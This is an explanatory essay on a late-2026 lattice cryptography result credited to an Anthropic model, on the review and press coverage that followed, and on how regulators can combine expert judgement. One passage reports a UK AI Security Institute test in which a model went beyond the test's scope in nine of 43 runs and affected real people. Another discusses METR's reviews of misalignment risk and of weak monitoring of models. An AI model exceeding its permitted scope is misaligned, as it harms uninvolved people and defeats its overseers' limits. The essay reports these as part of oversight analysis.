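The details came out gradually on Monday, 30 November. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted a hash of a paper's title. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text and that nobody can practically reverse. Posting it would have let him prove later that he had known the title. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether the strings match, and Michael DeBono found the title this way with help from two AI models. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it. The title concerned quantum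 algorithms for lattices, which was hard to reconcile with the RSA rumour.

Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote that day that he had obtained the result. He called it "very significant" and said it didn't concern RSA (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). Late that evening Anthropic published four papers, and CIRG published its assessment.

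### The rumour and the result

| | Rumour | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Target | RSA with 2,048-bit keys | The lattice problems behind two newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| Machine needed | Nobody said | A large quantum computer, which nobody has |
| Cost | Nobody said | Far more than 2^1000 operations, even for the smallest versions |

ML-KEM sets up encryption keys and ML-DSA signs messages. Both use structured lattices, which have an algebraic pattern that makes them more efficient. Systems based on unstructured lattices, which lack this pattern, are slower but may give an attacker less to exploit. Most practical attacks don't use the pattern, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, so the two kinds of lattice are in effect equally hard for them to break. The algorithm in Anthropic's main paper does use the pattern.

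The algorithm matters because of how its running time grows, even though a number of steps like 2^1000, which has 302 digits, would normally be reason to dismiss it as impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, the running time grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had believed possible.

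Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older attack costs 2^(n/2) operations and a new one costs 2 to the power 16 × (log₂ n)².

| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 |

The new attack needs less computation than the older one only in the last row, where neither could ever run. Computer scientists call such an algorithm galactic. It still changes what a designer can rely on. Doubling n squares the amount of computation the older attack needs, but raises the new attack's exponent by only about a quarter at first and by less after that. If researchers could reduce the 16 to 2, the two attacks would need the same amount of computation at a block size of 256. Nobody knows whether a comparable improvement to the real algorithm is possible, although CIRG thinks it reasonable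 to expect some improvement soon.

The standards, however, get stronger by adding blocks, which increases k while n stays at 256. The work required for the new attack rises very steeply with k. So "security grows more slowly with key size than we thought" is misleading for these standards, although it is correct for keys that grow by increasing n.

The claim mattered in practice even without a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older algorithm. Someone can record encrypted data today and decrypt it when a suitable machine exists, and some of that data will still be sensitive in ten years. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), published within hours of the papers,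 told customers that their data and connections were safe. That statement is sound for the known attacks, but it is also partly a forecast when applied to recorded data.

The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on these lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence. Its strength depends on how hard Anthropic looked, so the group asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood the attempts, and how much effort they put into each.

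Anthropic's own view of the future is less clear. Otto reports that the company concluded the method could not become a real-world threat. But Reuters, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), reported that the result had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in the two standards. These statements are consistent if "could not" means that Anthropic tried to make the attack practical and failed, but not if it means that nobody ever will. CIRG left open whether anyone will.

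### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

CIRG lists 21 members and offers advice on how to disclose a break, tell those affected and prepare for the next one. One member, Divesh Aggarwal, urged people on NIST's forum in 2024 to check Chen's lattice algorithm before working out its consequences. Anthropic shared its results with several members on 16 November, so the group had two weeks before the papers came out to consider how much danger the results implied.

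Because of this early access, readers in 2026 got the claim and an expert estimate of the attack's cost on the same evening. When Chen posted his algorithm, the experts Aaronson consulted a week later still weren't ready to give a verdict. Before estimating the cost, CIRG had tried to optimise the attack with help from AI models, and it had made assumptions favourable to the attacker. This makes the estimate more convincing than one based on a clumsy first version, because a critic can't dismiss it by pointing out an easy saving.

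In its assessment, CIRG also advised organisations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support, which in ML-KEM and ML-DSA means using more blocks. It also encouraged organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to build systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. It asked NIST and other standards bodies to prioritise more varied designs, even if they were less efficient. Ryan, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, told organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys was a greater risk than the attack.

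CIRG's website gave no rules for choosing its members. Otto found that it also didn't explain how the group would select incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, who announced the group, works at Anthropic, and the group's first assessment was of Anthropic's research. Weis replied that CIRG was "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group". Its members serve in a personal capacity, which limits their employers' responsibility for what they say but doesn't remove the members' own interests. Four members list a company among their affiliations, and one of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards.

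HAWK's designers had a similar stake in the attack on their scheme, and their knowledge made them useful reviewers. One way to check for bias is to ask whether the conclusions suit the reviewers. CIRG predicted improvements to the attack and recommended work on alternatives, whereas someone defending the standards might have stopped at the 302-digit figure for the computation the attack requires. CIRG was also polite to Anthropic. It welcomed research of this kind, and its assessment did not discuss whether two weeks of private review had been necessary.

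The number of people who checked the work matters separately from their independence. Anthropic shared the results with "several of us", and the assessment doesn't say which members read which papers or whether anyone disagreed. Some of the 21 experts may have trusted a colleague's judgment, and by Goldman's reasoning their agreement would add little. The group called its assessment initial. Martin adds that only AI models had compared the formal statements in Anthropic's Lean proofs with the papers.

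All the members are cryptographers or theorists, and none lists an AI company as an affiliation. They were well placed to judge whether a theorem about very large lattices threatens a standard that uses small ones. But they also forecast that the attack will soon improve, and AI systems may do much of that work. The pace depends on the models as well as the mathematics, so someone who knows what the next models can do should have helped with the forecast.

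In defence of the arrangement, only a few people in the world could have assessed these papers quickly, and a company has to choose someone to show them to first. The public also didn't have to rely on the group for long, because Anthropic published the papers the same evening and any cryptographer left off the list could then look for a mistake. Independence would matter far more if CIRG ever advised a company to withhold a result, because outsiders would have only the members' names by which to judge that advice. The group would do well to publish its rules before that happens, including who pays its costs, how members declare interests and whether a company can delay a statement. Publishing them during a quiet period would also mean the group doesn't have to launch a website during a panic.

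### A procedure for reporters

1. Trace each source back to someone with first-hand knowledge.
2. Ask whether each expert has read the work, and how much of it.
3. Consult both fields, and ask each about its own part and about the step between them.
4. Put the target and the cost in the headline, or say that they are unknown.
5. State what would change the story.

Tracing sources would have ruled out most of the weekend's apparent evidence. This table shows what evidence each person or group seems to have had when they spoke.

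| Source | Date | What they had | What a reporter could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's "bombshells" post | 26 November | Reports from people he trusted | An unpublished result probably existed |
| The post about RSA | 27 November | Other rumours | Nothing about RSA |
| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | 28 November | Public information | Public information confirmed no practical break |
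| Musk | 29 November | Unknown | Nothing without a source |
| Kobeissi | 30 November | A copy of the result | It didn't concern RSA |
| Aaronson's explanation | 30 November | The title and what he had heard | The subject, but not the full cost |
| CIRG | 30 November | The papers, which several members had had for two weeks | The approximate cost against the standards |

Coinbase had an obvious interest in calming its customers, but its statement was a good model for anyone without inside knowledge. The company said it had seen no specific, actionable information about an immediate threat, which is narrower than saying there was no threat. Constantin was equally clear about access, telling readers that The Next Web had not seen the result and that Kobeissi said he had a copy.

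The second step is necessary even with an excellent expert. Before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) explained the result in *Now It Can Be Told*, working from its title and what he had heard. He wrote that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for a quantum computer, and that he expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. He made clear that the paper wasn't out yet and that he was assuming the claim was correct. After its release, he added what he called the most important new information, that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, which is the number of blocks. According to this update, quoted by Tsai, the effect on real encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part. The title had mentioned "small rank", but a reporter couldn't have known how important that condition was.

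Kobeissi's post shows why the third step is needed. As a cryptographer with a copy of the paper, he could judge what the result was about. He also wrote that the result seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude. A paper can show what its authors proved, but it is weaker evidence of how much help the model had. A machine-learning specialist would want the logs, the number of failed attempts and a list of what people suggested. Without these, a reporter can say that the algorithm exists and that Anthropic credits its model with finding it, but not how easily someone else could get a similar result.

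Reporters can also misattribute claims after finding the right document. CIRG wrote that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in several kinds of attack. Martin reported that the panel itself "found no quantum improvement" against the less structured lattices, which turned a company's account of its own unsuccessful search into an independent finding. Otto wrote that, according to the group, breaking the encryption used today would take a galactic number of operations, but the group's figure was for this particular attack. Better attacks on the same standards already exist, though they are still far from practical.

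On 28 November, an editor could have used the headline "AI labs said to hold unpublished code-breaking result; no evidence that RSA is broken". After publication, it could have been "AI finds theoretical weakness in newer encryption, but attack needs over 2^1000 steps". Both are less dramatic than "global chaos", and the second may be too long for some front pages. An editor shortening it should cut the reference to AI before the target, because readers need to know which encryption the story is about. Martin's headline, that the discovery "is not a threat", left out both the target and how many steps the attack needs. It was also broader than the article, which said that the discovery posed no *immediate* threat.

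The last step is to tell readers how to judge later news. In this case, a story could have said that the danger would increase if someone found a version of the attack that beat the best known attacks at the sizes in use, or if the method began to work on unstructured lattices. A change in NIST's advice would matter too. Ryan expected the implications to take weeks or months to sort out, so silence from NIST in the first few days meant very little. A reporter should also keep different results apart. CIRG warned in a footnote that Anthropic's algorithm was separate from recent attacks that use ordinary computers against structured lattices. Those attacks were only slightly faster than exponential and came from OpenAI's work on another problem. A reporter who confused the two could easily have made the false claim that a fast attack runs on a laptop.

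### Hinting, waiting or publishing

Aaronson defends what he did as honesty. He writes that in 21 years of blogging he has tried to answer every question as openly as he can, and that his offence was refusing to lie when commenters asked about the rumours. Declining to answer wouldn't have been lying, but it would also have been a hint, because readers can guess why someone who always answers suddenly declines. The defence is weaker for the "bombshells" sentence, which, according to Recht, Aaronson put in a blog post of his own.

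The sentence was apparently true, or at least consistent with Anthropic's papers, but nobody could act on it sensibly. A company that believes RSA is broken should hurry towards lattice encryption, while one that believes lattice encryption is broken may be tempted to stop, which CIRG thought would be a mistake. A reader who knew only that there was a bombshell couldn't tell which of these situations the hint described, and the rumour that it was RSA was wrong. Aaronson's post the next day was much better because he ruled out imminent danger from the result he knew about. He still didn't name the target, and said he couldn't reveal more on the record.

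Recht blames both the people who spread the rumours and the company that kept the papers back. He argues that Anthropic could have posted them on 16 November and nothing would have happened. He is persuasive about the delay, since software companies had no flaw to fix in the meantime and no attacker could use the method. But he also calls the work "a total nothing result" and describes its target as a proposed scheme, although ML-KEM is a standard in wide use. He is indifferent because he believes nobody may ever build a useful quantum computer. Anyone who agrees can ignore the paper and the whole effort to replace RSA, but governments are planning for the possibility that someone will build one. Recht also accuses Anthropic of running a scare campaign, but offers no evidence that the company started the rumours or wanted them to spread.

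Knodel thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure, and that journalists should have turned to independent cryptographers and standards bodies instead of joining in the commentary. If everyone had done so, the public would have heard of the result and its enormous cost at the same time. But waiting works only if nearly everybody does it. Suppose each person who knows about a result has a 3% chance of talking during a two-week embargo. With ten people, the chance that at least one talks is about 26%. With fifty, it is 78%. A company that briefs outside cryptographers, government officials and a conference audience should expect a leak, and if the people who know about the result stay silent after that, only people who know nothing about it will be discussing it.

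Aaronson and Recht disagree about almost everything else, but both ask why Anthropic didn't publish once the rumours had started. Its reviewers may have needed time to look for a quick improvement that would have made the attack dangerous. That could justify some delay after 16 November, but it is a weaker reason for waiting through the last weekend. By then the reviewers had had the papers for twelve days, and people were asking chatbots whether they were safe.

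Someone could have issued a holding statement before the paper was published. It needed to contain only what Kobeissi said on Monday: a result existed, it didn't involve RSA, and the paper would be out within days. None of this would have helped an attacker. But if a company denies every harmless rumour, its silence about the next one will suggest that the danger is real. A reviewing group could reduce this problem by answering every prominent rumour in the same words, such as "we are reviewing a result and will report by Friday", whether or not the result is dangerous. That reply wouldn't have ended the speculation about RSA, so for a result already known to be harmless, the company and its reviewers should agree at the first briefing to publish immediately if word gets out, even if the assessment is unfinished.

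## How regulators can obtain and use joint expert judgement

A regulator may hear of a dangerous finding months before the public does, but usually only because the developer chose to report it. The developer ran the model, holds the logs and knows which attempts failed. The few other people who could check its account may work for it or for a competitor. Some details are too dangerous to publish, and a decision may be due within days. A regulator can't do much about this during an emergency, so it should decide beforehand what evidence it will demand.

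### The evidence list

| Demand | What the developer should hand over | What the regulator could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim in parts | Separate statements, including the joining step, with the evidence for each | A conclusion that depends on a step nobody tested |
| Raw results | Outputs, logs and scores from every run, with the model version and its tools | A summary that covers only the best or worst runs |
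| Baselines | The best result without the model, and how hard anyone tried to get it | An old danger presented as new |
| Failed attempts | The number of runs, the money spent and the targets that resisted | How easily someone else could repeat the success |
| Reviewers' fields and interests | Who judged which statement, who paid them and who can stop them publishing | A joining step that no reviewer answered for |
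| Dissent | Each reviewer's first judgement and any objection that remains | Agreement that came from deference |
| Redactions | Each removal, the reason for it and whether a conclusion depends on it | A public report that is more reassuring than the full one |

If the regulator has only a day, it should first ask the developer for the claim broken into its parts and for the reviewers' names. A developer that has done the work can produce both in an hour, and the regulator can use them to decide which logs to read.

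### What current law provides

Most of the relevant laws and public bodies give regulators a way to get evidence from developers, but few require that someone who understands the field at risk read it.

| Law or body | What it can obtain | Can it compel a developer? | Must reviewers know the field at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, access to a model and evaluations by independent experts | Yes, with fines | No, the criteria concern expertise in AI |
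| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluations by outsiders, with exceptions | Only companies that sign it | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports | Yes, with civil penalties | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, with civil penalties | No |
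| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Access to models by agreement | No | No, though the TRAINS taskforce can supply such people |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models by agreement | No | No legal requirement |

The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and in serious cases restrict the model's sale. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Panel members must have expertise in AI and be independent of developers, and the same criteria apply to the experts the Commission appoints. A virologist could therefore qualify only with expertise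 in AI as well, and the Act does not require the panel to include one.

The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to requiring joint review. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, and outside evaluators need significant expertise in that risk as well as experience of testing models. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so the second exception could apply often. A regulator could narrow it by accepting a pair of specialists, one from each field, who jointly sign the step in the assessment that connects their fields.

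SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. If they redact a published document, they must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are valuable because a company may discover a danger long before it releases the model, whereas the AI Act's duties mostly apply to models on the European market. SB 53 might not cover a new attack on encryption. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model helping with biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but doesn't clearly include a mathematical discovery that people later use for an attack.

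The British institute has no power to compel developers, but it has published results that a developer can't have welcomed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. It reported the incident publicly on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis in October alongside a further independent report. Voluntary access can therefore produce candid findings, although a company that dislikes them can decline the next test.

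### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some outside reviewers already use unpublished evidence, mostly on terms the developer sets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims, which a reviewer can accept or reject separately. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if such misalignment existed.

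In October, the evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if one arose. A regulator who read only "METR agrees that the risk is low" wouldn't know that the conclusion depends on limited capabilities and so needs checking again for every more capable model.

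Unpublished examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read the public report, however carefully, would have been too reassured.

Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledged that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but couldn't check the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after receiving its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but a regulator shouldn't have to depend on a company choosing not to use a veto.

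METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The greater access meant that readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

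Readers could see everything the reviewers wrote in October, when the evidence was fairly thin, but only part of what they wrote in November, when it was much better. A regulator with legal powers could read the full version of both and require the public version to include a description of what was missing.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February edition, concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix on the differences. Regulators could publish their own reviews this way at almost no cost.

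Regulators can learn more from these reviews about arranging access than about combining two kinds of expertise, because misalignment and automated research are largely questions within AI. If the claim were about a pathogen, METR could check what the model did, but a biologist would also have to sign the joining step.

### Washington and the undisclosed weaknesses

The hardest recent case began with private disclosures. Two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affect the security of some cryptography currently in use. On the NSA website, the agencies assessed that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

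That wording could describe a threat that is immediate but narrow, or one that is widespread but not immediate. The agencies also made the assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so the developers helped judge the importance of their own discoveries. The agencies had to consult them, since they understood the work best. But the agencies named no independent reviewer, so the public can't tell whether there was one.

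The same day, the NSA told owners of systems that carry classified and military information to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, present "a significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance also told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some widely used on websites.

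On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this statement appears to refer to the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures. Two days later, the companies gave an assurance that the private findings don't affect those standards.

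In that joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or exact timelines, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause in research. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of a coordinated attempt by the government and the companies to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

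Two companies found weaknesses separately, which would be good corroboration if they had found the same one, but they didn't say they had. Both are also moving up the replacement of their own encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is better evidence that they take the findings seriously, because it is expensive and companies don't usually do it just to make an impression.

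Much of the rest comes from people whom reporters didn't name:

| Report | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with it | People familiar with the matter, in the New York Times |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused | Two unnamed people, in a Reuters story |
| The NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings | The same two people |
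| The companies haven't cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power | Unnamed, in Axios |
| The administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models | Unnamed, in Axios |
| P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption, is "broken" in the cryptographers' sense | One unnamed source, quoted by Bruce Schneier |

Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Accounts differ on whether all three companies paused. The Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says they did, and cites one source as saying Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that this is unclear.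 Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposed rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Soghoian's summary of the Reuters story says the NSA had "already shut down" the research, whereas the story says the companies paused at the NSA's request. The evidence for the request looks fairly solid, since several outlets reported it and nobody denied it, though the outlets may share sources. It's unknown whether the companies had any real choice.

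### The case for restriction and the case against slowing research

A software flaw can be fixed with an update, but replacing a cipher across banks, hospitals and old equipment takes years. During that time, a published method of breaking it would help every attacker, including anyone who has been storing encrypted messages to read later. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, which the companies guard themselves. If the remaining obstacle is computing power, a thief with a lot of it would gain the most. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on the record and thought the government was right to decide who sees what, and when.

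Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees with part of this. A Turing Award winner for her work on the foundations of cryptography, she welcomes coordination between companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. But she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack and review, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. As the article discloses, Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, although her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

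Whether to keep a weakness secret depends mainly on how long the secret would last. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance each year of finding the same weakness independently. The secret then has an 80% chance of lasting long enough for defenders to replace the vulnerable systems if that takes one year, 51% if it takes three and 33% if it takes five. On these invented figures, secrecy is worth having only if defenders replace systems quickly, and they will do so more quickly if they know which to replace first. This favours disclosing what is vulnerable but withholding the method. In the December case, the official statements named no algorithm. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

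A pause in research is harder to justify than a delay in publication, because a pause keeps defenders from finding other weaknesses and does not stop a rival who is already looking for them. A pause of a few weeks could still make sense if a company's security is so poor that every new result might be stolen, but the better remedy then is to fix the security and resume research.

Requiring clearances would also shrink a pool of reviewers that is already too small. Some of HAWK's designers, who confirmed the attack on it, work in the Netherlands and might never get an American clearance. Letting the NSA see findings first would create a conflict of interest, because the agency attacks systems as well as defending them and could exploit a weakness it learns about. If a rule does give the NSA first access, an agency that only defends systems should receive the findings at the same time.

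### Who can catch an error

Regulators often treat disclosure as a question of who might misuse the information. It also determines who can discover that the information is wrong.

| | Secret review | Tiered access | Full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | The developer, officials and cleared reviewers | Also selected specialists and companies that must act | Anyone |
| Who can catch a mathematical error | Cleared cryptanalysts | Invited cryptanalysts, if the right subfield is present | Any cryptanalyst, including ones nobody thought to invite |
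| Who can catch a faulty joining step | Nobody, unless both fields have access and meet | A joint panel | People from either field, though nobody has the duty to look |
| Who can catch bad official advice | Very few people | The companies that apply it | Engineers, users and critics |
| Main danger | A shared mistake can last for years | Outsiders mistake access for agreement | Attackers get the method too |

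Chen's 2024 lattice algorithm shows how much the number of readers can matter. Suppose 400 people, the number who joined the discussion server, read the paper and two found its error. If each reader had the same chance of finding it, that chance was about 0.5%, and a secret panel of ten would have found it only 5% of the time. Selected experts should do much better. If each had a 5% chance, ten would find the error 40% of the time and a hundred would almost always find it. These figures are rough because nobody knows how many people read the paper closely, but they suggest that approval by ten secret reviewers is poor evidence that a difficult proof is correct.

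Secrecy does much less harm when someone can run the attack. An official can make up keys of several sizes and ask the company to break them, without anyone explaining the method. Two or three people could do this in a day. The test would show whether the attack works at those sizes, but a joint panel would still need to make the estimate for full-size keys. If the unnamed sources in Axios are right and the companies lack only computing power, that estimate is the part that most needs outside review.

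The December disclosures fell between secret review and tiered access. Cloudflare had a briefing, and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed issue existed. But Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have sworn secrecy and could lose access if they speak. If so, outsiders can't infer anything from their silence, and an expert who thinks the government has misjudged the danger can't warn anyone outside. Meanwhile, outsiders guess, as the software engineer Filippo Valsorda did when he tried to infer the target from the methods that the NSA's guidance singled out. He may be right, but attackers can read the guidance too, so leaving the target out of official statements may have given less protection than it seemed to.

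Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them talk and have NIST speak for the government. A workable version is tiered access with an end date. For a weakness in a deployed cipher, the private period would have to be longer than the Cryptography Incident Review Group's two weeks, perhaps many months. Reviewers should be free from the first day to state whether they have seen the evidence, which part they judged and whether they dissent, since none of this reveals a method.

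### When the two fields disagree

Suppose a banking regulator asks whether criminals will be able to afford a newly reported attack within a year. The machine-learning specialists put the probability at 30%, because they expect better models to improve the attack. The cryptanalysts put it at 2%, because they see no way to improve the attack.

Before using these estimates, the regulator should find out why they differ. It can ask each group to answer again, assuming the other is right about its own field. If the cryptanalysts raise their estimate from 2% to 20%, most of the dispute is about AI progress, and the regulator should give more weight to the machine-learning specialists on that question. If the cryptanalysts still say 2%, the dispute is about the mathematics or the step that joins the two fields. A smaller test might then help, such as giving a newer model a fixed budget to improve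 a harmless version of the attack.

Regulators may not have to wait for that before deciding. This table shows the earlier rule for precautions, p × L > C, worked through with invented figures.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if the claim is true | Probability needed | At 30% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks list every system that uses the cipher | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% | Act | Act |
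| Banks re-encrypt records that must stay secret for years | $5 million | $100 million | 5% | Act | Wait |
| Banks shut down the affected services | $400 million | $800 million | 50% | Wait | Wait |

Only the middle row needs a ruling. Re-encrypting brings an expected net gain of $25 million if the machine-learning specialists are right, and an expected net loss of $3 million if the cryptanalysts are right. The regulator should therefore go ahead unless it gives the machine-learning specialists' view less than about an 11% chance (3/28) of being the better one, so it doesn't have to decide which group is right.

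Some regulators will want a simpler rule. They should choose it before they see the estimates, or they will be tempted to pick one that gives the answer they prefer. Amazon's weapons study used the lower of its two panels' estimates. That rule suits costly measures that are hard to reverse. For cheap precautions against permanent harm, the higher estimate is safer, if the panel that gave it can defend its reasoning to the other panel. A majority vote is the worst choice, because the result would depend on how many people the organiser invited from each field.

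The regulator should then publish its decision, along with both estimates, the name of the official who made the decision and the finding that would reverse it. If the evidence is secret, the regulator can still publish both estimates and a review date.
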